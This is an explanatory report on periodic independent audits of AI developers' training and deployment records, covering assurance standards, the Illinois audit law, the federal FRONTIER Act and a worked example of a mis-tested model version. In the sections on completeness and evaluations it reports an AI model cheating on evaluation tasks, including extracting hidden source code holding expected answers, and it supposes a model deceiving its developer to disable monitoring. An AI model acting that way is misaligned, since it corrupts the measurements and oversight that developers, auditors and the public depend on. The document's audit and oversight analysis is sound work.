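# Mandatory audits of AI records: how periodic independent audits of training and deployment documentation would work

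## What a records audit is and what it can show

A records audit of an AI company is an independent review, repeated at set intervals, of the company's documents and logs. The auditor checks whether those records are complete and true, and whether they show that the company did what a law or its own policy requires. The company may be a developer, which trains a model or substantially modifies one, or a deployer, which uses an AI system in its own work or on the people it deals with. A record is any document, log, dataset manifest or message that shows what an organisation did, when, and on whose authority. Listed companies have long had to submit their accounts to this kind of scrutiny, but most AI companies have not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to have an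 outside party audit their compliance every year.

Suppose a developer releases a new model and says that it tested beforehand whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that the score fell below the level at which company policy requires extra safeguards. To check this, an auditor asks for the dated test result, the identifier of the model version tested, and the approval that followed. All three may be in order, or they may show that the tested version was three weeks older than the one released to the public, or that the approval was dated after the launch. Nobody outside the company could discover either problem by using the model.

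### The parts of an audit

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, defines three roles that apply to a records audit. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for the matter under examination. The "practitioner", here the auditor, gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The intended users, such as a regulator or a hospital choosing a model, rely on that conclusion. An exercise that reassures only the developer's own management does not meet the standard's definition of an assurance engagement.

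The auditor compares the evidence with criteria, which are the rules, standards or promises that apply. For the weapons test, these would include the company's safety policy, which specifies when to test and who must approve. A law may add others. For instance, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits developers of the most capable models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Vague criteria can prevent an audit from reaching a conclusion. If the policy requires a test "before release" but never defines release, the auditor can't determine whether the company broke it by letting its own engineers use an untested model for two months.

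The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US listed companies, and its standard *AS 1105* gives rules of thumb for judging how reliable evidence is. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes through someone else. An auditor who exports a test result from the evaluation system therefore has more reliable evidence than one who receives a PDF from the compliance team. When the company itself has produced the information, the auditor must test its accuracy and completeness or test the company's controls over them. This requirement is especially important in AI audits because the developer produces nearly all the records.

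The audit ends with an opinion, a written conclusion on whether the company's statement is free of material misstatement. Misstatements may be deliberate or accidental, and they include omissions. A developer that reports a passed test and leaves out two failed ones has misstated its test results, even if everything it published is true.

### How much confidence an opinion carries

Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance by how much risk remains that their opinion is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor works until the risk of approving a materially wrong statement is acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the company tested the released version before release, as its policy requires. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material misstatement. Limited assurance on the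 weapons test might involve reading the test report and interviewing the team that ran it. Reasonable assurance would probably require going into the evaluation system, matching the tested model's identifier to the one in production, and confirming that the approver had the necessary authority on the date of approval.

Readers can easily mistake the weaker conclusion for the stronger. Under the international standard, limited assurance need only raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential", which auditors can do with widely varying amounts of work. An audit summary that omits the level of assurance is therefore close to useless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate four-step scale for AI companies, and audits at the highest step can rule out significant deception.

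### Whether a rule is sound, and whether people follow it

Much of an auditor's work concerns controls, the routines a company uses to prevent or catch mistakes. Suppose a developer requires its head of safety to sign a model's test results before release. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial controls, an auditor would examine such a rule in two ways. The first is design effectiveness, which means the rule would do its job if competent people with the proper authority followed it as written. The sign-off rule has a design fault if it lets engineers alter the model after the signature without a new test. The second is operating effectiveness, which means those people did follow the rule. A soundly worded sign-off rule still has an operating fault if the head of safety signed two of the year's eight releases after launch.

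A walkthrough is often enough to judge whether a control is well designed. The auditor follows one model from the request for a test to the launch, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and questions people at each step. Judging whether the control works in practice requires more testing. The PCAOB ranks the available tests from weakest to strongest as asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again independently, and it does not accept asking alone as sufficient evidence that a control works. Testing over a longer period also yields better evidence, which is a good reason to repeat audits and to cover the whole interval between them.

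Financial auditors can call a control effective even if it failed once or twice. That tolerance is more reasonable for a control applied to thousands of invoices than for dangerous-capability tests. A developer may have only a handful of major releases in a year, and a single unreviewed release could do harm. With so few releases, the auditor can examine every one instead of sampling.

### What the auditor tests in a record

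None of this helps if the records can't be trusted, a problem that archivists and drug regulators have both worked on. Under Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1* (2017), the records-management standard that Australia has adopted, authoritative records have authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. In *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells manufacturers that it wants data to be attributable to a person, legible, recorded at the time, original or a true copy, and accurate. Five properties account for most of what makes the record of an AI developer's test trustworthy.

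The auditor has to establish that a recorded event took place. The law firm Alston & Bird's (2018) summary of FDA warning letters sent to drug makers since 2014 lists manufacturing records of activities that nobody had performed. A report on testing an AI model for weapons-related risks could likewise describe a run that never happened. The auditor can look for traces that a real run leaves elsewhere, such as the log of computing jobs and the model's raw answers.

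Completeness is harder to check because an auditor may not know that a record is missing. The same warning letters include cases of unreported failing results and "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it gives the desired answer. If the developer ran the weapons test five times, scored above the threshold in four runs and published only the fifth, the published result is genuine but badly misleading. The FDA has a workable rule that lets a manufacturer set aside a result for a documented scientific reason but requires it to keep the invalid result on file, together with the investigation that justified setting it aside.

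AI testing needs a rule like this, since the choice of what to exclude can decide the outcome. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated on its tasks. METR was estimating the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it dropped those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. If a company kept only one of these figures, the number would be accurate, but an auditor couldn't judge how much it depended on the treatment of cheating.

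An accurate record also needs context. The FDA gives the example of the number 23, which means nothing without a unit, a date, and the identity of the person and instrument that produced it. Likewise, a score on a weapons test means nothing without a record of the model version, the prompts, the tools the model could use, and whether its safeguards were on. In the opening case, a correct score attached to the wrong version would not meet this requirement.

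The strength of a record as evidence also depends on when it was made. A memo about the test written after a journalist called may be honest, but it is weaker evidence than a log entry from the day of the run. The best support is an audit trail, which is a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped history of how a record was created and who changed or deleted it. Ordinary software often lacks one. The International Council on Archives' *Records in Business Systems* (2019) points out that data in business systems is increasingly the only evidence of what an organisation did, although nobody designed those systems to keep records. In a typical case, a results dashboard replaces last week's score with this week's, and the developer can no longer prove what the score was on launch day.

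Last, someone with the authority to approve the release must have done so, preferably after reading the result. Alston & Bird's list includes signatures from people who had not performed the review they signed for. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the reporter Keach Hagey, says that Altman told OpenAI's board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. The board member Helen Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. The account rests on insiders' recollections. If it is right, a request for the three dated approvals would have quickly shown that two were missing.

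Auditors may miss forged or altered documents. The PCAOB expects them to do more work when something suggests that a document is not genuine or that someone has altered it, but it does not expect them to be experts in authenticating documents.

### How it differs from evaluations, red teams, inspections and certificates

Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true and "evaluation" to mean measuring the properties of a model or an organisation. Their proposal for auditing AI companies combines the two, but a records audit is mostly verification. It can establish that the weapons score fell below the threshold and that the right person approved the release on the right day. An adequacy assessment would address whether the threshold is sensible, because it reviews whether the safeguards would be good enough even if the company followed its policy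 perfectly.

In a model evaluation, testers measure what the model itself can do, and they can catch measurement errors that cause no discrepancy in the records. In one task, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An auditor who compared the reported score with the log would have found that they matched. However, an evaluator who receives the final model can measure it well and never learn that the developer's published result came from an older version.

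Evaluators rely on the developer's word for much of what a records audit would check. METR wrote in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made it more confident that its results for GPT-5 were not misleading. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI again answered a questionnaire, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. A questionnaire is a form of inquiry, which the PCAOB ranks as the weakest kind of evidence. Someone with access to the underlying records could check the answers against them and so provide stronger evidence.

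In a red-team exercise, testers deliberately attack a model. They might discover that it refuses a dangerous request but answers it when they split it into six innocent-looking pieces. A fixed set of evaluation tasks would probably miss this weakness, and the company's records would not mention it if nobody had found it before.

Government inspectors have legal powers that a hired auditor lacks, and may be able to arrive without notice. Some FDA warning letters concerned audit trails that companies had disabled at the time of inspection. If an auditor comes by appointment, the company may turn logging back on beforehand, and the auditor would detect the interruption only if it had left a gap in the log.

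Certification compares an organisation or product with a published standard and ends in a certificate. A certifier could find that a developer has no procedure for vetting its data suppliers, which the standard requires but the developer's own policy doesn't mention. An auditor working from the policy alone would not report the missing procedure, because the developer complied with its policy.

### Where the idea came from

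The elements, levels of assurance and tests of controls proposed for AI audits all come from financial auditing. Much of the early work on auditing algorithms concerned systems that researchers could examine only from outside. Farley and Lansang (2025) note in *AI Auditing* that in 2017 Kroll and colleagues treated auditing as the examination of a black box. They also quote an auditor from a 2022 survey of the field by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, who said the law was probably the biggest barrier because automatically collecting public data could breach a website's terms of service and therefore violate a US computer-crime statute.

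Farley and Lansang give an example of what outside testing can't explain. An insurer advertises the fairest possible rates, but customers complain. An auditor submits test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. The auditor can find the reason only with access to the insurer's systems and development practices. The model relies on old data, from a time when those areas had many young drivers and more reported accidents. Farley and Lansang conclude that governments should mandate such audits, with professional auditors, established standards and public oversight of the auditors, much as in finance.

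The US government had made part of that case a year earlier. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, published a report on holding AI companies to account. One chapter, NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), describes documentation as "a critical input to transparency and evaluation". Many organisations that commented wanted developers to keep records of design choices, training data and the test results for each version. One suggested that developers keep, at a minimum, everything needed to retrain the model. The agency agreed that companies should keep such records throughout development and deployment and for some years afterwards. Commenters' proposals for how long to keep them after deployment ranged from three years to at least seven.

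A companion chapter, NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024), supports mandatory independent evaluations where the risk warrants them, as a check on false claims. It also sets out the main objections, which were that accepted standards did not exist and that audits would burden small firms. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put the cost of an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another commenter thought this was modest compared with the cost of developing the system. Cost is a weak objection for the companies that the Illinois audit rule covers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The objection about standards is stronger, because almost two years later Brundage and colleagues still described the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent.

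## Which laws and bills require audits of AI developers

As of December 2026, Illinois is the only US state that requires annual audits of AI developers, and those audits begin in 2028. A bill in Congress would create a national audit requirement and override the Illinois one. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the year. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under any of these arrangements, so their wording is the best guide to how much an auditor could check.

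### Whom the Illinois Act covers

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538) applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company may exceed the threshold by building on someone else's model. For example, if the original training took 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company adds 3 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

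Only a "large" frontier developer needs an auditor, meaning one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, the requirement covers a small laboratory that belongs to a big company. A start-up that has spent billions on training but has barely begun to sell anything does not need an auditor, though it must publish basic facts about its models and report serious incidents.

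From January 1, 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so anyone can see a year ahead which developers should be commissioning audits.

### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor examines whether the developer complied with Section 10 of the Act. That section mainly requires the developer to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out its protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious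 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels that would be dangerous, the safeguards for those levels, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company.

Section 10 also requires a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, in which a large developer must summarise its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements, including a large developer's statements about its compliance with its own framework.

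This ban means the auditor has to check more than internal procedure and compare the company's public statements with its records. The Act excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor also needs to know what the company knew when it made the statement. For example, if an executive says in March that no model has reached the company's danger level for biological weapons, the statement is probably excusable if a test in April shows that one has, but hard to defend if a test in February had already shown it.

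Section 15 separately requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, a deadline that shortens to 24 hours when people are in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt. On the plain wording, the audit doesn't cover this duty. If a model deceived its developer in order to disable monitoring, seriously enough to count as a critical incident, and the developer reported this three weeks late, the auditor would not have to mention the delay. The auditor could still examine how the developer handled the incident, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, and Section 10 requires the developer to follow it. If the framework commits the developer to reporting within 72 hours, the late report also breaches the framework.

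Section 17 of the Act, however, suggests that the audit does cover incident reports. It lets a developer satisfy the Act by complying with a federal law or guidance document that the state has designated. The state may designate only a text that requires independent audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting, at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. Because Section 10 does not clearly require that much, the legislature may have intended a wider audit than it wrote into the section. State guidance could settle the point before 2028.

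### What the first audit could cover

The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties both start on January 1, 2028. An auditor who began work that day could judge whether the framework's controls were well designed, but not whether they had worked over a period, because the framework would have no history under the Act.

They would have other material to examine. The Act sets no later start date for transparency reports, internal-use summaries or the ban on false statements, so these apply throughout 2027. The ban may also cover statements about frameworks that predate the Illinois requirement, because the Act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and California has required large developers to publish theirs since January 2026. A company that falsely claimed in 2027 to be following its existing framework would seem to break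 the Illinois ban, even though Illinois would not yet require it to follow that framework.

Under the Act, a developer must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act does not set the period the audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it. On a literal reading, a company could sign the contract in December 2028 and receive its first report in 2029. That report would be late, but it could cover almost a full year of the framework in use. An audit in January 2028 would be prompt but would mostly assess the written framework. The Act also does not specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, which so far give little guidance on AI developers.

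### Records and penalties

The Illinois Act relies on documents but has few rules about keeping them. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. It must also keep for five years any information it redacts from a published document. Neither rule covers the underlying test logs, release approvals, dataset manifests or messages.

The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but this right doesn't oblige anyone to create or preserve records. If a developer's test system deletes the models' raw answers after 90 days, an annual auditor might find only those from the last quarter of the year. The framework could require the developer to keep such records, but the developer writes the framework and can leave that requirement out.

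The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It applies to a large developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue. For the biggest developers it is negligible, and the public embarrassment of a missing or critical audit report will probably matter more to them than the fine.

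### The audit clauses that California and New York lost

California considered requiring audits before Illinois did. Its SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required annual independent audits from 2026 for developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Unlike Illinois, it would also have required developers to keep their safety tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, for as long as the model was available plus five years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His main objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone was using them in risky settings.

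California's next attempt, SB 53, had an audit clause in mid-2025 that would have taken effect in 2030. Legislators removed it before the final votes, and the law that Newsom signed in September 2025 requires published frameworks and incident reports but no outside check of either. New York's RAISE Act included an annual audit when it was introduced in March 2025, but legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill in June. The Illinois clause revives an idea that both larger states had dropped.

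### The federal bill

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft went far beyond safety to cover workforce development, AI literacy and cybersecurity. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire a federally licensed independent verification organization (IVO) to check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. The summary gives no audit interval, but Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*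 (2026) puts it at six months.

In July the two sponsors replaced this part of the draft with a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the 10^26-operation threshold and divides the IVO's work into two exercises for two groups of companies. It defines both groups by revenue and spending over the preceding 36 months, again counting affiliates.

A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, must commission an annual audit of its compliance with its own framework. A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, must also have a licensed IVO assess whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

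Counting spending as well as revenue changes who needs an auditor. A start-up that has sold $60 million worth of services in three years and spent $1.5 billion on development would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. A company with $700 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years would need only the Illinois audit. The federal test seems better suited to catastrophic risk, since a model can be dangerous before it earns anything. One weakness is that the Commerce Department official in charge, a new Under Secretary for AI Security, may raise the thresholds but never lower them. If developers learn to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power, those models could fall below the thresholds, and only Congress could bring them back under the audit requirement.

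The compliance audit is narrower than its Illinois counterpart because the auditor compares the company's conduct only with its framework. The audit doesn't cover transparency reports or other public statements unless the framework mentions them. The penalties are much heavier. Each violation can cost up to $1 million, and each day it continues counts as a new violation, so an audit 30 days late could cost $30 million.

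Section 5 of the bill lets the IVO decide how often to report on the adequacy assessment, but requires a report at least every six months. A very large developer would therefore face at least three reports a year, two on adequacy and one on compliance. The IVO must also send a supplementary report within seven days if it concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, for example because a model has gained a new capability. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time.

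The bill's audit requirements would take time to begin. If it became law on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to issue rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs, and large developers would have to hire their compliance auditors by July 1, 2028. They would have to hire an IVO within a year after the government licensed the first one with capacity for the work. If the government licensed that IVO in January 2028, the first adequacy report might not appear until mid-2029. If no organisation qualified for a licence, the duty to hire an IVO would never start.

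The bill goes somewhat further than Illinois on records. A very large developer and its IVO must keep each adequacy report and its supporting materials for at least five years. For the compliance audit, the developer has to keep only the report. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but objects that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. The objection is sound, because no clause in the bill requires the developer to keep a log that the IVO has not yet asked for, and a log deleted before then never becomes supporting material. The Under Secretary could probably fix this without new legislation by making record-keeping one of the minimum requirements for frameworks.

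### Does a compliance audit reward weak promises?

A pure compliance audit, which checks only whether a developer followed its own framework, can give developers a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer promises to test every model version for weapons risks within ten days of release and does so for nine versions out of ten. Another promises to test "where appropriate" and does so once. The audit would report a deviation by the first developer, which in Illinois could also be fined for breaking its own framework, but would report none by the second, even though it tested less.

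The Illinois Act only partly protects against weak frameworks. A developer's framework must describe its approach to all ten subjects, but the Act sets no minimum standard for that approach. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. This lets outsiders see whether the developer has weakened a promise, but it doesn't help them identify a framework that was weak from the start.

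The FRONTIER Act addresses this objection better. It requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for all frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. A well-written minimum would rule out "where appropriate". For very large developers, the IVO then judges whether the safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company with $3 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending over three years would have to meet the federal minimum, but no IVO would review it. The objection would still apply to such companies if the minimum were low.

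It is also unclear how an IVO would weigh benefits against catastrophe. Suppose a widely used medical model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year, which the model's benefits could easily outweigh, but many people would still refuse to take that risk. The bill directs the IVO to consider both probability and magnitude but does not specify how much extra weight, if any, to give the worst outcomes. Two competent IVOs could therefore read the same records and reach opposite conclusions, which should not happen when compliance auditors check whether a test took place before release.

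The bill is also weak on what happens after an unfavourable assessment. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The listed penalties apply to a company that fails to respond or misrepresents its response, but not to one that responds honestly and does too little. Regulations may set out when corrective action becomes mandatory. Otherwise, the pressure to act comes from publication until the danger becomes imminent. The IVO must then alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. This power presumably won't cover most inadequate safeguards, because they won't create an imminent danger of catastrophe.

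The compliance audit is still useful because an adequacy assessment needs someone to have verified the records. An IVO that relies on a false test result will misjudge the safeguards, however good its methods are. But it would be a mistake to present a clean compliance report as evidence that a model is safe.

### What the bill would do to state law, and its prospects

The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill doesn't define "new", so a state might argue that its existing law is not new. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

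The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on any state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill won over some critics. In a press release from Trahan's office, which Capitol Releases reproduces, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits of AI companies, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. The July preemption is narrower in subject but has no end date, and either version would have stopped the Illinois audit.

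The bill could also leave a period with no audit, because its ban on state rules takes effect immediately while developers get a year to arrange their first federal audit. If it became law on July 1, 2027, developers would escape the Illinois audit due from January 2028 and would not need a federal one until July 2028. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations. The June draft protected them from retaliation, and so does the Illinois Act. This matters for audits because an employee may be the only person who can tell an auditor that a record is missing.

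Congress has made little progress with the bill. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In August one of its cosponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee session in September to amend it (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By the middle of that month, committees had approved eleven other AI measures over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service, so the thresholds and intervals in the July text may change. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs.

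### Promises to the White House and Anthropic's own bill

Voluntary audits may arrive sooner. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?*. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

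Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place. Until then, an auditor can collect documents and learn how the company works, but will have no common standard for judging its controls. The companies could choose auditors before anyone knows what skills the standards will require. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that abandoned them would not break any audit law. Even so, the accord could provide the first practical experience with such audits a year before the Illinois duty begins.

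Anthropic has also proposed a law, and Politico published the company's confidential draft on October 16, 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, which would make it easier to find enough of them but would remove the government's main way to exclude incompetent or compromised ones. The government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

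### The audit duties side by side

The federal entries below follow the June draft and the July bill.

| Law or proposal | Companies covered | What the auditor compares them with | Interval | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year | Section 10: framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, truthful statements | Annual, from January 1, 2028 | Yes |
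| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Annual | Only if enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in 36 months | Acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation | At least every six months | Only if enacted |
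| Great American AI Act draft | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Both the framework and its adequacy | Reportedly every six months | No, a discussion draft |
| White House Accord | Six companies that agreed to the December deadline | Standards for internal controls due January 31, 2027 may serve | Auditor in place by December 31, 2026 | No, voluntary |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No audit duty in the final laws | None | Binding on other duties |

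## What an auditor would check in training records

The Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act set the criteria for an audit, but neither lists the records an auditor should check. Those records build up over months. Staff plan a model and collect data for it, then run training jobs on thousands of chips. The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights (the numbers the model has learned so far). Engineers fine-tune a late checkpoint, testers evaluate the result, and someone approves the release.

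### The records each stage leaves

| Record | The auditor's question | What a failed check looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Model inventory | Does it list every model the company trained or changed in the period? | A training job in May produced a model that isn't on the list |
| Data manifest | Did the run use these files, in these versions? | The manifest names a filtered dataset, but the job read the unfiltered one |
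| Run configuration and code version | Which settings and code produced this model? | An engineer had unsaved edits when the run began, so the recorded code isn't the code that ran |
| Checkpoints | Which earlier version did each one come from? | Nobody can identify the checkpoint from which engineers made the released model |
| Compute use | Does every block of chip time belong to a recorded run? | 200,000 chip-hours match no run |
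| Evaluation results | Which checkpoint did the testers use, and did they keep every attempt? | The report gives a score but no checkpoint |
| Risk assessment | Did its writers have the final results for this model? | It quotes a score from the previous model |
| Release approval | Did an authorised person approve this version after the last test? | The approval predates the final evaluation |
| Access logs for weights | Who copied or replaced the weights, and did they have permission? | Someone downloaded the weights with the account of an engineer who had left |

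The auditor should begin with the inventory, because they will use it to choose which models to examine. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), a set of audit steps from an industry security group, tells auditors to check the inventory against training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems. Suppose a developer lists 14 models, but the job logs show 17 training runs. Two of the extra runs crashed on the first day, but the third produced a coding model that the company's own engineers used for five months. An auditor who sampled only from the developer's list would miss the coding model, even though Illinois requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use.

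A data manifest lists the datasets used in a training run. Before asking whether the developer had the right to use them, the auditor must check that the manifest matches what the run used. For instance, a developer's lawyers might withdraw a set of medical forum posts in January, and staff might then delete it from the manifest while the training job keeps reading a copy saved in December. The auditor can catch this with hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if anyone alters the file. If the job log recorded the hash of each file the job read, the withdrawn posts would appear in the log but not in the manifest.

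Compute records need to cover more than the final training run. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's estimate that its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million to build, of which $2 million went to the final pre-training run. The rest paid for processing data, searching for good settings, and work after pre-training. An auditor who saw only the final run's records would miss the experiments, including any abandoned model that had shown a dangerous ability.

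Access logs for the weights mainly help defend against theft, but they also support every other check, because anyone with write access to the stored weights can swap the tested model for another. For this reason, the Cloud Security Alliance wants developers to digitally sign weights and checkpoints and validate them before deployment.

### A worked example: the wrong version tested

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, both before release and after any material change. A score of 40% would trigger extra safeguards. The developer has announced that its new model passed. The auditor assembles this history, with each fingerprint shortened to four characters.

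| Date | Event | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| March 2 | Main training ends | a41f |
| March 5–9 | Testers run the weapons evaluation, and the model scores 31% | a41f |
| March 11 | The head of safety approves the release | None on the form |
| March 12–16 | Engineers fine-tune the model so that it refuses fewer harmless biology questions | c97e |
| March 20 | The company compresses the model and launches it | e20b |
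| March 27 | Testers evaluate the launched model, which scores 38% | e20b |

The auditor works backwards from the model that customers use. They calculate the fingerprint of the file on the production servers, e20b, which doesn't match the a41f in the March 9 test report. The mismatch alone proves little, because companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and compression changes the fingerprint even without further training. The auditor asks an engineer to repeat the compression on the model with fingerprint c97e, and watches it being done. The resulting file has the fingerprint e20b, so the launched model is a compressed copy of c97e.

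According to the job log, c97e was made by fine-tuning a41f for four days, starting after both the test and the approval. Nobody had tested the fine-tuned model when it went on sale.

The company might answer that the fine-tuning was not a material change because it used only a thousandth of the original computing power. If the framework doesn't define "material", the auditor has to judge. The company's case is weak here because the engineers wanted to make the model answer more biology questions, which could easily affect a biological weapons test, and the testers evidently thought a new evaluation was worthwhile.

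The auditor should report that the control failed, even though the later score stayed below 40%, because the company learned only a week after launch that its model was within its own limit. The auditor would also check whether the announcement that the model had passed broke the Illinois ban on false statements, and whether the year's other releases had the same problem. The approval form has no space for a fingerprint, so the head of safety couldn't have known which version the signature covered. The company could fix this by having its deployment system block any file whose fingerprint is missing from a signed approval. Compressed copies would need their own entry on the form.

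### What EU law makes developers write down

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed documentation rules. Article 11 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Once the high-risk rules apply to a system, its developer (the "provider" in the Act) must prepare the documentation listed in Annex IV before putting the system on the market, and then keep that documentation available to national authorities for ten years. Annex IV is especially useful to an auditor because it requires test logs and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. In the example above, an auditor could tell from the signed reports alone that the last one came a week after launch.

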